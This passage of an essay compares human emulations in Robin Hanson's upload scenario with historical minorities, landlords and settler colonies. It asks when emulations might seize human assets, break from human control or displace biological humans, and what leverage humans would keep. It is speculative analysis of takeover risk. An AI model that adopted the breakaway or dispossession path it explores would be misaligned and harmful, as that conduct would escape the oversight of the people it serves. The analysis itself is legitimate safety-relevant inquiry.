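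Jha uses a simple model to explain why this mattered. A town contains locals and outsiders, and the outsiders can more easily move elsewhere. In each period, people decide whether to stay, whether to produce and whether to attack someone. If both groups sell the same goods, a strong local who attacks an outsider takes the outsider's property and may also scare off a competitor. If the outsider sells something locals can't get elsewhere, driving him away makes it scarcer and more expensive.

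This protection fails if locals can seize or copy whatever makes the outsiders useful. It can also fail if a few outsiders grow rich while everyone else stays poor, because in a bad year people may prefer seizing that wealth to keeping future trade. Jha therefore adds that the groups need a peaceful way to share the gains. In the ports, any Muslim could join the pilgrimage trade, so competition among Muslims kept their prices down. *What prevents Hindu-Muslim conflict*, a summary of his argument by Rocking Our Priors, also lists the condition that the weaker group can credibly threaten to leave or stop producing.

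To test the theory, Jha compared Hindu-Muslim riots in former medieval ports and in other towns between 1850 and 1950, long after Europeans had ended Muslim dominance of overseas trade. About 10% of the 59 former ports had at least one riot, compared with about 40% of the other towns. After he accounted for geography and medieval history, the ports had about a fifth as many riots as similar towns. The ports were also poorer and more religiously mixed, and both traits are usually associated with more violence. Between 1950 and 1995, the ports had about half as many riots as similar towns.

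Jha used natural harbors to check whether Muslim merchants had simply settled where people were already tolerant. Medieval ships needed these harbors, whose locations had nothing to do with the townspeople's attitudes. The results pointed in the same direction, but most were too imprecise to settle the question. He had better evidence against the explanation that the medieval ports were peaceful because they were still trading. Silt had closed 13 of them to overseas shipping, and these had about as few riots as the rest. Towns that were overseas ports in 1907 were no more peaceful than other towns.

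Jha thinks the peace lasted because the ports had developed customs and organizations that kept the two groups useful to each other. In some ports, Hindus who sailed overseas lost their caste, which discouraged them from copying the Muslims' business. In Surat, a Muslim trading community called the Bohras funded clinics that also treated non-Bohras, and specialized in trades that many Hindus avoided, such as hardware. In Ahmadabad, less than 140 miles away, Hindu and Muslim artisans had competed for the same wealthy patrons, and residents lived in 356 walled enclosures with gates they barred at night. Ahmadabad had about the same proportion of Muslims as Surat, but riots there in 2002 killed more than 324 people.

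Tolerance outlasted the original trading advantage by two centuries, which is encouraging, but emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would experience two centuries in 73 days. At five times human speed, it would take them 40 years. Muslims in the ports had also found new ways to be useful. In 2005 they made up about 18% of the urban population in districts governed from former medieval ports, but almost 40% of the small traders. The ports therefore don't show that a group can stay safe after it stops being economically useful.

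### Jewish lenders in Russia and Germany

In Hanson's 1994 scenario, human investors lend to new emulations. These investors would be more like Jewish moneylenders in the Russian Empire, whose debtors sometimes attacked them, than like the Muslim merchants.

Grosfeld, Sakalli and Zhuravskaya (2020), in *Middleman Minorities and Ethnic Violence*, studied pogroms (mob attacks on Jews) between 1800 and 1927 in the Pale of Settlement, the part of the Russian Empire where Jews were allowed to live. They divided the area into cells half a degree across, each of which had, on average, a 0.5% chance of a pogrom per year. During political turmoil, such as a revolution or the assassination of a tsar, a local crop failure raised this chance by 2.9 percentage points. In calmer times, crop failures did not make pogroms more likely, and even the famine of 1891, the empire's largest, did not set off ethnic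 violence.

The risk of a pogrom also depended on the work Jews did. When turmoil coincided with a local crop failure and high grain prices, the estimated chance of a pogrom was 12.5% in places where all the moneylenders and grain traders were Jewish. It was about zero where no moneylenders and only 17.6% of grain traders were Jewish. A large number of Jews in other occupations did not increase the risk. This makes it unlikely that mobs were simply blaming Jews for every misfortune.

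Grosfeld and her colleagues think the violence began when lenders and borrowers could no longer count on doing business in the future. After a bad harvest, a lender would normally give a peasant more time to pay, because both wanted the relationship to continue. During a revolution, the peasant could not credibly promise to pay later, so the lender demanded immediate payment, which the peasant couldn't make. Jews might have become lenders more often where people already hated them, which would make their occupation seem to matter more than it did. The researchers consider this unlikely, partly because of records of earlier violence.

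The same occupation that made this crisis more dangerous for Jews had protected them in an earlier one by making them useful to the majority. Grosfeld and colleagues cite research on the Black Death, when mobs across Western Europe attacked Jews but spared those in towns where Jews provided loans and trading services.

Emulations and their human creditors could have the same trouble as the peasants and lenders. If a crash cut emulations' wages while a disputed election made it unclear whether courts would enforce old debts, human lenders would want their money back immediately, and an emulation might have to sell the computer she runs on to repay them. If she ran at 1,000 times human speed and her bank closed for the weekend, she would wait five and a half subjective years to find out whether she could have more time to repay. Loan contracts could reduce this danger by automatically postponing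 payments whenever wages fell below the cost of hardware.

*Religion, Division of Labor, and Conflict* (Becker and Pascali, 2019) covers more than 1,000 cities in Germany over 600 years and describes a case where, unlike in the pogroms, the majority took over the Jews' business. Jews had an advantage in moneylending because they were more literate than Christians and the Catholic Church banned lending at interest. They lost that advantage in regions that became Protestant after 1517. Persecution and anti-Jewish publications then became more common in Protestant areas relative to Catholic ones, and the change was larger in cities where Jews were already established as moneylenders. Luther's writings against Jews might explain the general difference, but they don't easily explain why it was larger in those cities.

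Jha suggests that something similar happened in Spain before its rulers expelled the Jews at the end of the fifteenth century. The rulers had depended on educated Jews as administrators, but by then Jews who had converted to Christianity could do the same work. Uploading could make biological humans replaceable in this way very quickly. If emulations needed a difficult repair that only a few biological engineers could do, they would have good reason to protect those engineers. But once one of them uploaded, emulations could copy her as often as they liked and would no longer need the others.

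### Owners who no longer work

Muslim merchants and Jewish lenders worked for a living, but the retired humans in Hanson's scenario would resemble landlords who lived in the city on rent from farms they rarely visited. A government could give such a landlord's land to his tenants without losing any of the harvest, because the tenants already did the work.

Landlords have nevertheless often kept their land for centuries. *Autocracy and Redistribution* (2015), by the political scientist Michael Albertus, examines when they lost it, mainly in Latin America. Albertus found that dictatorships took more land than democracies did, even though poor voters greatly outnumber landlords. In democracies, landlords could often use legislatures and courts to block or weaken reform. He argues that large seizures usually require rulers who have broken with the landowners, want to weaken them, and face few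 institutions strong enough to stop the seizures.

Peru's military government, which took power in 1968 under General Juan Velasco, fits this description. It broke up the great estates and paid many of the owners in bonds that inflation later made almost worthless. In Japan after the Second World War, the American occupation authorities had no ties to Japanese landlords and made them sell most of their rented land to the tenants. Inflation also wiped out most of the value of what these landlords were paid.

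If emulations followed this pattern, human owners would be in the most danger when a small group of emulated leaders with no human relatives or partners took control. If owners used their wealth to influence the government, its leaders might want to ruin them as rivals, but if they stayed out of politics, they would have nobody to defend them in the legislature or the courts.

Government bondholders also collect income without working, and governments have treated them very differently. After the Napoleonic Wars, the British government owed about twice the country's annual income, and it kept paying the interest throughout the nineteenth century. Many bondholders could vote or sat in Parliament, most taxpayers could not vote, and the government expected to borrow again. The Bolsheviks, who wanted to destroy the class that held many of Russia's bonds, canceled the country's old debts in 1918,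 soon after seizing power. Germany continued to recognize the bonds it had sold during the First World War, but by the end of 1923 inflation had made them almost worthless. Emulations could likewise ruin human savers without formally confiscating anything, if the savings were in a currency that emulations controlled.

Pensioners tend to get more sympathy. In Detroit's bankruptcy, which began in 2013, most retired city workers lost 4.5% of their basic pensions and their future cost-of-living increases, while police and firefighters kept their basic pensions in full. Some bondholders lost more than half of what the city owed them. The pensioners did better partly because private foundations and the state of Michigan contributed hundreds of millions of dollars. They could also vote on the settlement, and many lived near the people who would have had to explain a larger cut.

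This gives some support to Hanson's comparison between biological humans and retirees, but suggests that it would weaken over time. An emulation's former boss would seem like a pensioner to her in the first year, but later a human investor she had never met, whose family had been collecting interest since before most emulations existed, would seem more like a bondholder. These few cases are illustrations rather than a fair sample, because governments that seize property attract much more attention than those that could seize it but don't.

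### What humans could offer

Humans who wanted to be safe without working would need to own or control something that emulations wanted and could neither copy nor seize. They would begin with four main assets:

| Asset | Could emulations copy it? | Could emulations seize it? | When would it stop protecting humans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | No | Yes | When taking it became cheaper than renting it |
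| Capital | Yes, by saving and building | Yes | When emulations had enough of their own |
| Legal legitimacy | Yes, but slowly | No | When emulations trusted other courts more |
| Control of hardware | Yes, by building their own | Yes | When emulations could power and replace their own machines |

Jha lists land, machines and other wealth among the things a stronger group can seize, so owning them would not by itself protect humans for long. Emulations in a few dense cities would use little land, and at first they might find paying rent easier than fighting. Ordinary farmland would therefore be safer than the places emulations most needed, such as a riverbank beside a power station. Human landlords would also be safer if they competed with one another, as the Muslim merchants did. A single company that owned all the riverbanks could charge much higher rents, but its profits would make it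 an obvious target.

Human-owned capital would be useful to emulations while they needed loans. Suppose humans start with 99% of all capital and emulations with the rest. If emulations' capital doubled every month and humans' every two months, because humans spent more of their income, emulations would own half after about 13 months. With doubling times of 10 and 20 years, this would take about 130 years. In Hanson's scenario, most emulated workers would earn too little to save much, which would delay the change, but successful firms and clans could still save. Once emulations could borrow from one another, human lenders would be in the same position as Jewish lenders after the Reformation.

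Humans might use some of this wealth to pay a powerful clan to protect them. Jha warns that similar arrangements in Kenya and Indonesia gave local rulers a reason to allow occasional attacks on the merchants who paid them, so that the merchants would keep paying. The Ismailis, a Muslim trading community in East Africa, refused to pay political bribes and instead funded local public services, and Jha reports that they enjoyed unusual tolerance. Humans could follow their example by spending part of their income on backup power for data centers.

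Of the four assets, legal legitimacy would be the most like the Muslims' trading network. A court is valuable because many people accept its rulings, and an army that captured the courthouse would not gain that acceptance. Rival clans might prefer a human judge because she belonged to none of them. Medieval Italian cities similarly hired a chief magistrate, called a *podestà*, from another city because the leading local families did not trust one another to govern. But if a hearing took one day, emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would wait 2.7 subjective years for it. They would take most disputes to faster courts and might keep human judges only for the rare questions that could wait, such as whether one clan had broken a treaty with another. At five times human speed, the same hearing would take five subjective days, and human courts could remain useful for much longer.

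Humans' control of hardware would give them the most influence at the beginning. A large chip factory now takes several years to build, so emulations could not quickly replace the human-owned ones, however fast they thought. They might not need to if they could seize the existing factories and power stations and run them with robots. A seizure would be less useful if they still needed human crews, who, unlike retired investors, could refuse to work. The crews would be safest if emulations also expected them to keep working, since crews who often threatened to shut off the power would give emulations the same reason to attack that Japan had in 1941.

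## Settler colonies that broke from their parent states

Settlers are the closest historical parallel to emulations, because they began as members of the parent society and some of their descendants came to see it as foreign. Emulations who stopped using human courts and lenders might still think of themselves as human, just as Boston's colonists thought of themselves as English long after they had their own assembly, merchants and newspapers. Breen (1997), in *Ideology and Nationalism on the Eve of the American Revolution*, mentions Sarah Silsbe, a ten-year-old Boston girl who stitched into a sampler in 1748 that she belonged to "the English nation". She would have been about 37 when colonists began fighting the British army outside the town.

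Historians call the parent state of a colony the metropole. Four groups of settlers left theirs in very different ways:

| Settlers | From settlement to break | Main grievance | Violence | Relations afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirteen American colonies | 169 years (1607–1776) | Taxes from a parliament in which they had no members | Eight years of war and at least 25,000 American deaths, mostly from disease | Trade resumed quickly; a second war in 1812; peace since 1815 |
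| Spanish America | About 300 years (1490s–1810s) | Barred careers, higher taxes and trade restrictions | About 15 years of war, with heavy confiscations | Spain recognized Mexico in 1836 and some other states decades later |
| British dominions | 107 years in New Zealand (1840–1947), 154 in Australia (1788–1942) | A wish to run their own affairs | Small rebellions in Canada in 1837–38, but no war of independence | Close trade, and alliance in both world wars |
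| Rhodesia | 75 years (1890–1965) | Britain's refusal to grant independence under white minority rule | No war with Britain, but a civil war that killed more than 20,000 people | Sanctions, a brief return to British rule, and majority rule as Zimbabwe in 1980 |

The dominions separated from Britain gradually, so their dates show when each accepted a British law that ended London's power to legislate for it. South Africa was a violent exception, where Britain fought the Boers, settlers of Dutch descent, from 1899 to 1902.

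At 1,000 times human speed, emulations would live through the Americans' 169 years from settlement to independence in about two months, and Rhodesia's 75 in four weeks. At five times human speed, these periods would last 34 and 15 calendar years. But time alone is a poor predictor of a break. Georgia joined the American revolt only 43 years after its first colonists arrived, while Barbados, settled by the English in 1627, stayed loyal. Its planters also complained about British taxes, but they lived among a large enslaved majority and wanted British troops nearby. Emulations in a small clan might stay loyal to humans if they needed help against a larger clan.

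### Counting the word "America"

Richard Merritt, a political scientist at Yale, tried to date the change in the colonists' identity by counting words. For *Symbols of American Community* (1966), he recorded what newspapers between 1735 and 1775 called the colonies and their inhabitants. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nationalism*, he found that 1770 was the year when leading colonial papers used "America" more often than "British colonies". Breen cites Merritt's finding that English people persistently called the colonists "American" after 1763, about a decade before the colonists used the word for themselves.

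Cecconi (2021), in *From “British Subjects” to “American People”*, made a similar count in 110 newspaper texts about relations between the colonies and Britain. She divided them into three periods of about 33,000 words each and listed the names for people and places that occurred at least 20 times in a period:

| Word | 1764–1770 | 1771–1776 | 1777–1783 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonies | 86 | 91 | Under 20 |
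| America | 42 | 114 | 95 |
| Subjects | 37 | 27 | Under 20 |
| Americans | Under 20 | 27 | Under 20 |
| States | Under 20 | Under 20 | 141 |

Both counts suggest that the new identity became common only during the quarrel with Britain. In 1765, delegates protesting the Stamp Act, a British tax on printed paper and legal documents, still declared that they owed the king the same allegiance as subjects born in Britain.

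Word counts can mislead, however. In 1764 a New Hampshire newspaper listed "the loyal American" alongside the Englishman, the Welshman, the Scot and the Irishman as "British Brothers". The writer meant a kind of British person, much as a Texan today is also an American. "Americans" also became rarer in Cecconi's texts after independence, although people then had more reason to use the word. The texts came from both rebel and loyalist papers, and the mixture of letters, news and official documents changed between periods, so some of the differences may have nothing to do with identity. American Foreign Relations notes that other historians have dated the first American national feeling to 1740 or 1759.

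Researchers could do the same count on emulations' messages, comparing uses of "we humans" and "we emulations". They could also check whether biological humans were the first to treat the two as opposites. If emulations then took as long as the colonists to adopt the distinction, humans would have about two calendar years to react if emulations ran at five times human speed, and less than four days if they ran at 1,000 times.

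### Lesser subjects

Breen argues that the colonists became American because the English would not accept them as equals. Patriotism surged in Britain in the 1740s, helped by military victories, a growing press and new songs such as "Rule, Britannia". The colonists joined in enthusiastically. They fought the French in Canada, bought British goods, and assumed that being British made them the equals of people in England.

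In the 1760s the American colonists discovered that many English people did not see them as equals. The Scots elected members of Parliament and Ireland's Protestants had their own parliament, but the colonists had no vote in the Parliament that now taxed them. In 1765 John Adams, writing in the persona of a simple farmer, protested that colonists were "as handsome as old English folks" and should be as free. In 1768 Silas Downer, a Rhode Island patriot, told a crowd that obeying an absolute king would be less humiliating than obeying people who were themselves only the king's subjects.

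By Merritt's dates, the colonists adopted the name after the English had begun using it for them and after the Stamp Act. That order fits this account and is what social identity theory would predict, but it doesn't prove that the insult caused the change. Britain had driven France out of Canada by 1763, so the colonists needed the British army less just as they began to resent paying for it. They also owed British creditors more than £4 million on the eve of the Revolution, according to The New York Review of Books, and Chesapeake planters had borrowed half of it. Some debtors may have hoped that independence would free them from their debts.

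The historian Bernard Bailyn instead attributed the colonists' anger to a belief, learned from English opposition writers, that every new tax was part of a plot against liberty. Breen accepts that this shaped their language but doubts that it explains why they felt so personally humiliated. Breen's own evidence comes largely from pamphlets, sermons and newspapers, whose writers had a motive to present themselves as loyal subjects whom Britain had rejected. Still, they probably wouldn't have appealed to wounded pride so often if their readers had not felt it.

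An emulation would have an even stronger claim to equality than the colonists, because she would have lived as a biological human, while most colonists had never lived in England. If a law classed her as software, she might at first insist that she was human, as the colonists insisted that they were English. She might stop only after humans had rejected the claim many times.

Emulations who demand equality for themselves might not extend it to everyone else. Adams and several other colonial writers complained that Britain was treating white colonists like black people. They objected to their own place in the racial hierarchy but were willing to leave black people at the bottom. Emulations who won equal rights by arguing that they were human could later decide that slower biological people deserved fewer rights.

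### Careers that stopped at the border

*Creole Pioneers*, a chapter of Anderson's book *Imagined Communities*, describes a similar rejection in Spanish America. Creoles, people of European descent born in the colonies, shared the language, religion and ancestry of Spaniards from Spain. Around 1800 they made up more than 95% of the white population, yet only 4 of the 170 viceroys before 1813 were creoles. On the eve of the revolution in Mexico, only one bishop was a creole, although creoles outnumbered Spaniards from Spain there by 70 to 1.

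A Spanish official might work in Cartagena, Madrid and Lima before finishing his career back in Madrid, but a Mexican creole could usually serve only in Mexico and rise no higher than a post in its capital. There he met other creoles whose careers had stopped for the same reason. Anderson thinks these officials began to see the territory they could serve in as their country. Local newspapers spread the idea by reporting the territory's ships, prices, weddings and appointments on the same page. This explains why Spain's empire broke into 18 states, most of which followed the borders of its administrative districts.

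Creoles' exclusion from careers explains the timing of the wars less well, because Spain had favored its own natives for centuries before they began. In the eighteenth century Spain also raised taxes sharply, and its yearly revenue from Mexico grew from about 3 million pesos to 14 million, of which only 4 million paid for running Mexico. In 1808 Napoleon captured the Spanish king, and creoles had to decide whom to obey. Their exclusion from careers seems to have shaped which communities they were prepared to fight for, and the collapse in Madrid gave them the occasion to fight.

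Money can't be the whole explanation either. Spain's counterattack in Venezuela between 1814 and 1816 led to heavy confiscations from more than two-thirds of the landowning families, and many well-off creoles died in the wars. Anderson takes their sacrifices as evidence that they had come to believe in the new nations.

Brazil is a useful comparison because Portugal excluded its American-born subjects from high office less than Spain did. Brazil had no university, so the sons of its elite studied together at Coimbra in Portugal. The Portuguese court also fled to Brazil from Napoleon in 1807–08, and the king's son became emperor there in 1822. Brazil's war of independence was short, and the country stayed in one piece. With only one such case, nobody can tell how much of this was due to access to high office and how much to the royal family's presence in Rio de Janeiro.

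If governments reserved judgeships and cabinet posts for biological humans, emulations would meet colleagues who had run into the same barrier. They might come to identify with their data center or their country's emulations before emulations everywhere. Shared exclusion didn't keep the creoles of Spanish America united. Anderson blames this partly on distance, since a ship took four months to sail from Buenos Aires to Acapulco. Emulations could communicate much more easily. Even for emulations running at 1,000 times human speed, a message from New York to London and back would take little more than a subjective minute.

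Opening every career to emulations would be easy by law but harder in practice. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed who joined a human cabinet would have to either slow down for meetings or wait what felt like an hour or more for each sentence to end. Most would probably turn the job down. Equal careers are therefore a more realistic way to keep emulations loyal if they run near human speed.

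### Settlers who drew closer

The historian James Belich argues in *Replenishing the Earth* (2009) that ties between Britain and its settler colonies grew tighter in the late nineteenth century, a process he calls "recolonization". This suggests that settlers do not always drift away with time, and that New Zealanders in 1900 may have felt at least as British as their grandparents. The colonies had first grown through booms, in which borrowed money and new migrants paid for roads, towns and farms. When a boom collapsed, the settlers recovered by selling enormous quantities of food and raw materials to Britain.

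Refrigeration was the important change for New Zealand. In 1882 a ship carried frozen meat from New Zealand to London, and the colony's farms were soon supplying the city almost as if they were in the next county. Steamships and the telegraph also made the distance matter less. The settlers read British books and newspapers, called Britain "home" even if they had never been there, and often considered themselves better Britons than those who had stayed. About 18,000 of New Zealand's 1.1 million people died in the First World War.

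These settlers had few of the grievances that mattered in 1776. Britain had let them run most of their domestic affairs since the 1850s, and the Royal Navy protected them. They could also build careers in Britain. Ernest Rutherford, from New Zealand, directed Britain's leading physics laboratory, and Bonar Law, from New Brunswick in Canada, became British prime minister. A steady flow of British migrants also renewed family ties that would otherwise have faded, as they do among migrants' descendants today.

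Belich's account is evidence against the idea that colonies naturally separate with time. It doesn't show which condition mattered most, because self-government, trade, naval protection and new migrants all arrived together. The settlers it describes also depended on the parent state to buy their goods. After Britain joined the European Economic Community in 1973, New Zealand had to find other markets, and its especially close relationship with Britain faded. No conflict followed, but New Zealand had nothing to gain from one.

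Emulations could keep close ties with humans for a long time, as some settlers did with Britain, if humans let them govern themselves, bought their work and kept uploading people. Faster emulations would find this harder because they would experience a longer wait for each human reply. Steamships and the telegraph had the opposite effect on settlers, shortening their wait for news from London.

### Humans as the metropole

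If emulations broke away, biological humans might be in a position like Britain's after 1783. Britain had lost a war and 13 colonies, but nobody invaded London, and within a few years its merchants were again the Americans' main suppliers of manufactured goods. Spain recovered less well from losing its colonies, because it lost most of its American silver and much of the trade went to Britain, but it also survived as a state.

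Investors did worse than merchants. The peace treaty of 1783 promised that British creditors could collect their old debts, but American states and juries obstructed them for years. In 1802 the United States agreed to pay £600,000 to settle the remaining claims. Some creditors had recovered money by other means, but many had lost a large part of what they were owed. In Hanson's scenario, humans would live on income from such investments, so a break that was only painful for Britain could be disastrous for them.

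The settlers did not all side with one another. Cecconi estimates that about a third of the population were loyalists, though other historians put the share closer to a fifth. The rebels confiscated many loyalists' property, and around 60,000 loyalists went into exile. Some emulations might likewise stay loyal to humans in a crisis, but humans might have to offer them safe hardware to move to.

Britain survived American independence mainly because the Americans wanted to govern themselves in America and did not want land in Britain. Humans could hope for the same treatment if emulations wanted only to run their own data centers under their own laws. If emulations also wanted the rivers, power stations and land around those data centers, the humans living there would be in the position of the Native Americans whose land the settlers took.

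### Humans as the indigenous people

Britain sometimes restrained its settlers. In 1763, George III issued a proclamation that forbade colonists to settle beyond the Appalachian Mountains and allowed only the Crown to buy land from Native Americans there. The government mainly wanted to avoid further expensive frontier wars. Settlers and land speculators resented this boundary, and many ignored it. British officials later moved it west by treaty. After independence, the settlers' own government controlled the frontier. In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, and in 1838 soldiers forced about 16,000 Cherokees from their homes. Perhaps 4,000 died in the camps and on the journey west.

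The sociologist Michael Mann argues in *The Dark Side of Democracy* (2005) that settlers usually treated indigenous people worse when the settlers had more control over their own government. Officials and churches in the parent state wanted taxes, converts and peaceful frontiers, which gave them some reason to keep indigenous people alive. Settlers who wanted land had no such reason unless they also needed workers. Democracy among the settlers could make matters worse, because politicians had to please voters who wanted the land.

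California is one of his worst cases. Its indigenous population fell from about 150,000 in the late 1840s to about 30,000 by 1870. Disease and hunger killed many, but settlers also carried out massacres, and the elected state government paid for militia expeditions.

Rhodesia fits the pattern especially well. White people made up about 5% of its population, and a 1930 law had reserved about half the land for them. They declared independence in 1965 because Britain wanted progress toward majority rule before it would grant independence. Their declaration copied parts of the American Declaration of Independence and ended with "God Save the Queen".

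Anderson describes similar quarrels over slavery. In 1789 Spain issued a more humane slave law, but planters in its Caribbean colonies resisted it and had it suspended by 1794. During the later wars, slaves in Venezuela and Indians in Quito helped Spain fight the creoles. Anderson notes that a parent state would protect such people only up to a point and while it felt secure. Some of this help was also tactical, since freeing the rebels' slaves weakened the rebels.

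Mann's pattern has exceptions. Weaker control from the parent state often meant worse treatment of native peoples, but distant governments could also be cruel. The general who ordered the destruction of the Herero people in German South West Africa in 1904 came from Berlin, while the colony's governor had favored negotiation. In California, the federal government should have restrained the settlers if the pattern held, but it repaid much of what the state had spent on its militias. Native peoples in Canada, where British authority lasted longer, suffered fewer massacres than those in the United States, but Canada also had fewer settlers competing for farmland.

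The dominions are a difficult example to follow because self-government kept the settlers friendly to Britain but removed much of the protection that indigenous people had. In New Zealand, the Treaty of Waitangi of 1840 promised the Māori possession of their lands. By the 1860s, the settlers had their own parliament, which passed a law that led to the confiscation of more than three million acres of Māori land, and British troops fought on the settlers' side.

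When Britain gave Western Australia self-government in 1890, it tried to protect Aboriginal people through the colony's constitution, which reserved £5,000 a year for their welfare, or 1% of revenue once revenue passed £500,000. The settlers' parliament disliked the clause and passed a repeal in 1897, with London's consent. Humans might likewise grant emulations self-government in exchange for a fixed share of electricity. That promise would give a human town little protection if emulations could cancel it and no stronger government was willing to object.

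Humans could be in the position of the parent state in some places and of the indigenous people in others. A government in Washington or Beijing might resemble the parent state, with an army and something to trade. A town beside a hydroelectric dam would have neither, and could lose its water and power while the capital was still signing trade treaties. People in places that emulations didn't want might be left alone for much longer, as many Inuit were in the Arctic.

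### Without an ocean

The Atlantic protected Britain, because an American army could win the War of Independence and still be unable to reach London. Emulations might live in a data center 40 kilometers from the capital, on the same electricity grid as its hospitals, so neither side could withdraw across an ocean and leave the other alone.

Rhodesia is a closer parallel for emulated minds that share infrastructure with humans. It had no coast and no oil. The British navy patrolled off Mozambique to stop tankers from supplying it, but fuel kept arriving through South Africa and Portuguese-ruled Mozambique. After Mozambique became independent and South Africa reduced its support, Rhodesia's leader, Ian Smith, accepted the principle of majority rule in 1976. A breakaway data center could hold out in the same way while a friendly human government supplied its power, so humans would have to agree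 among themselves before they could put much pressure on it.

Slow answers worsened Britain's quarrel with its American colonies. A letter to London and its reply took at least two months, often longer. For an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, two subjective months would pass in about an hour and a half, so a human government that took an afternoon to answer a petition would seem slower than George III's did to the colonists. At five times human speed, two subjective months would take 12 days, and an ordinary government might manage to reply in that time.

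Settler populations also grew slowly enough for others to foresee being outnumbered. In 1840, about 2,000 Europeans lived in New Zealand among perhaps 80,000 Māori, and Europeans became the majority about 18 years later. If 2,000 emulations doubled in number every month, they would outnumber eight billion humans in 22 months. At the 25-year doubling time Benjamin Franklin estimated for the American colonies, this would take about 550 years. Expensive hardware might keep emulations much closer to Franklin's rate at first.

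Memory is the difference between colonists and emulations that most favors humans. By 1776 most American colonists had never seen England, while nearly every emulation in Hanson's scenario would remember living as a human. But most white Rhodesians in 1965 were immigrants, many of them from Britain, and their prime minister, Ian Smith, had flown for the Royal Air Force in the Second World War. Many remembered Britain, yet they broke with it when it threatened their control of the land.
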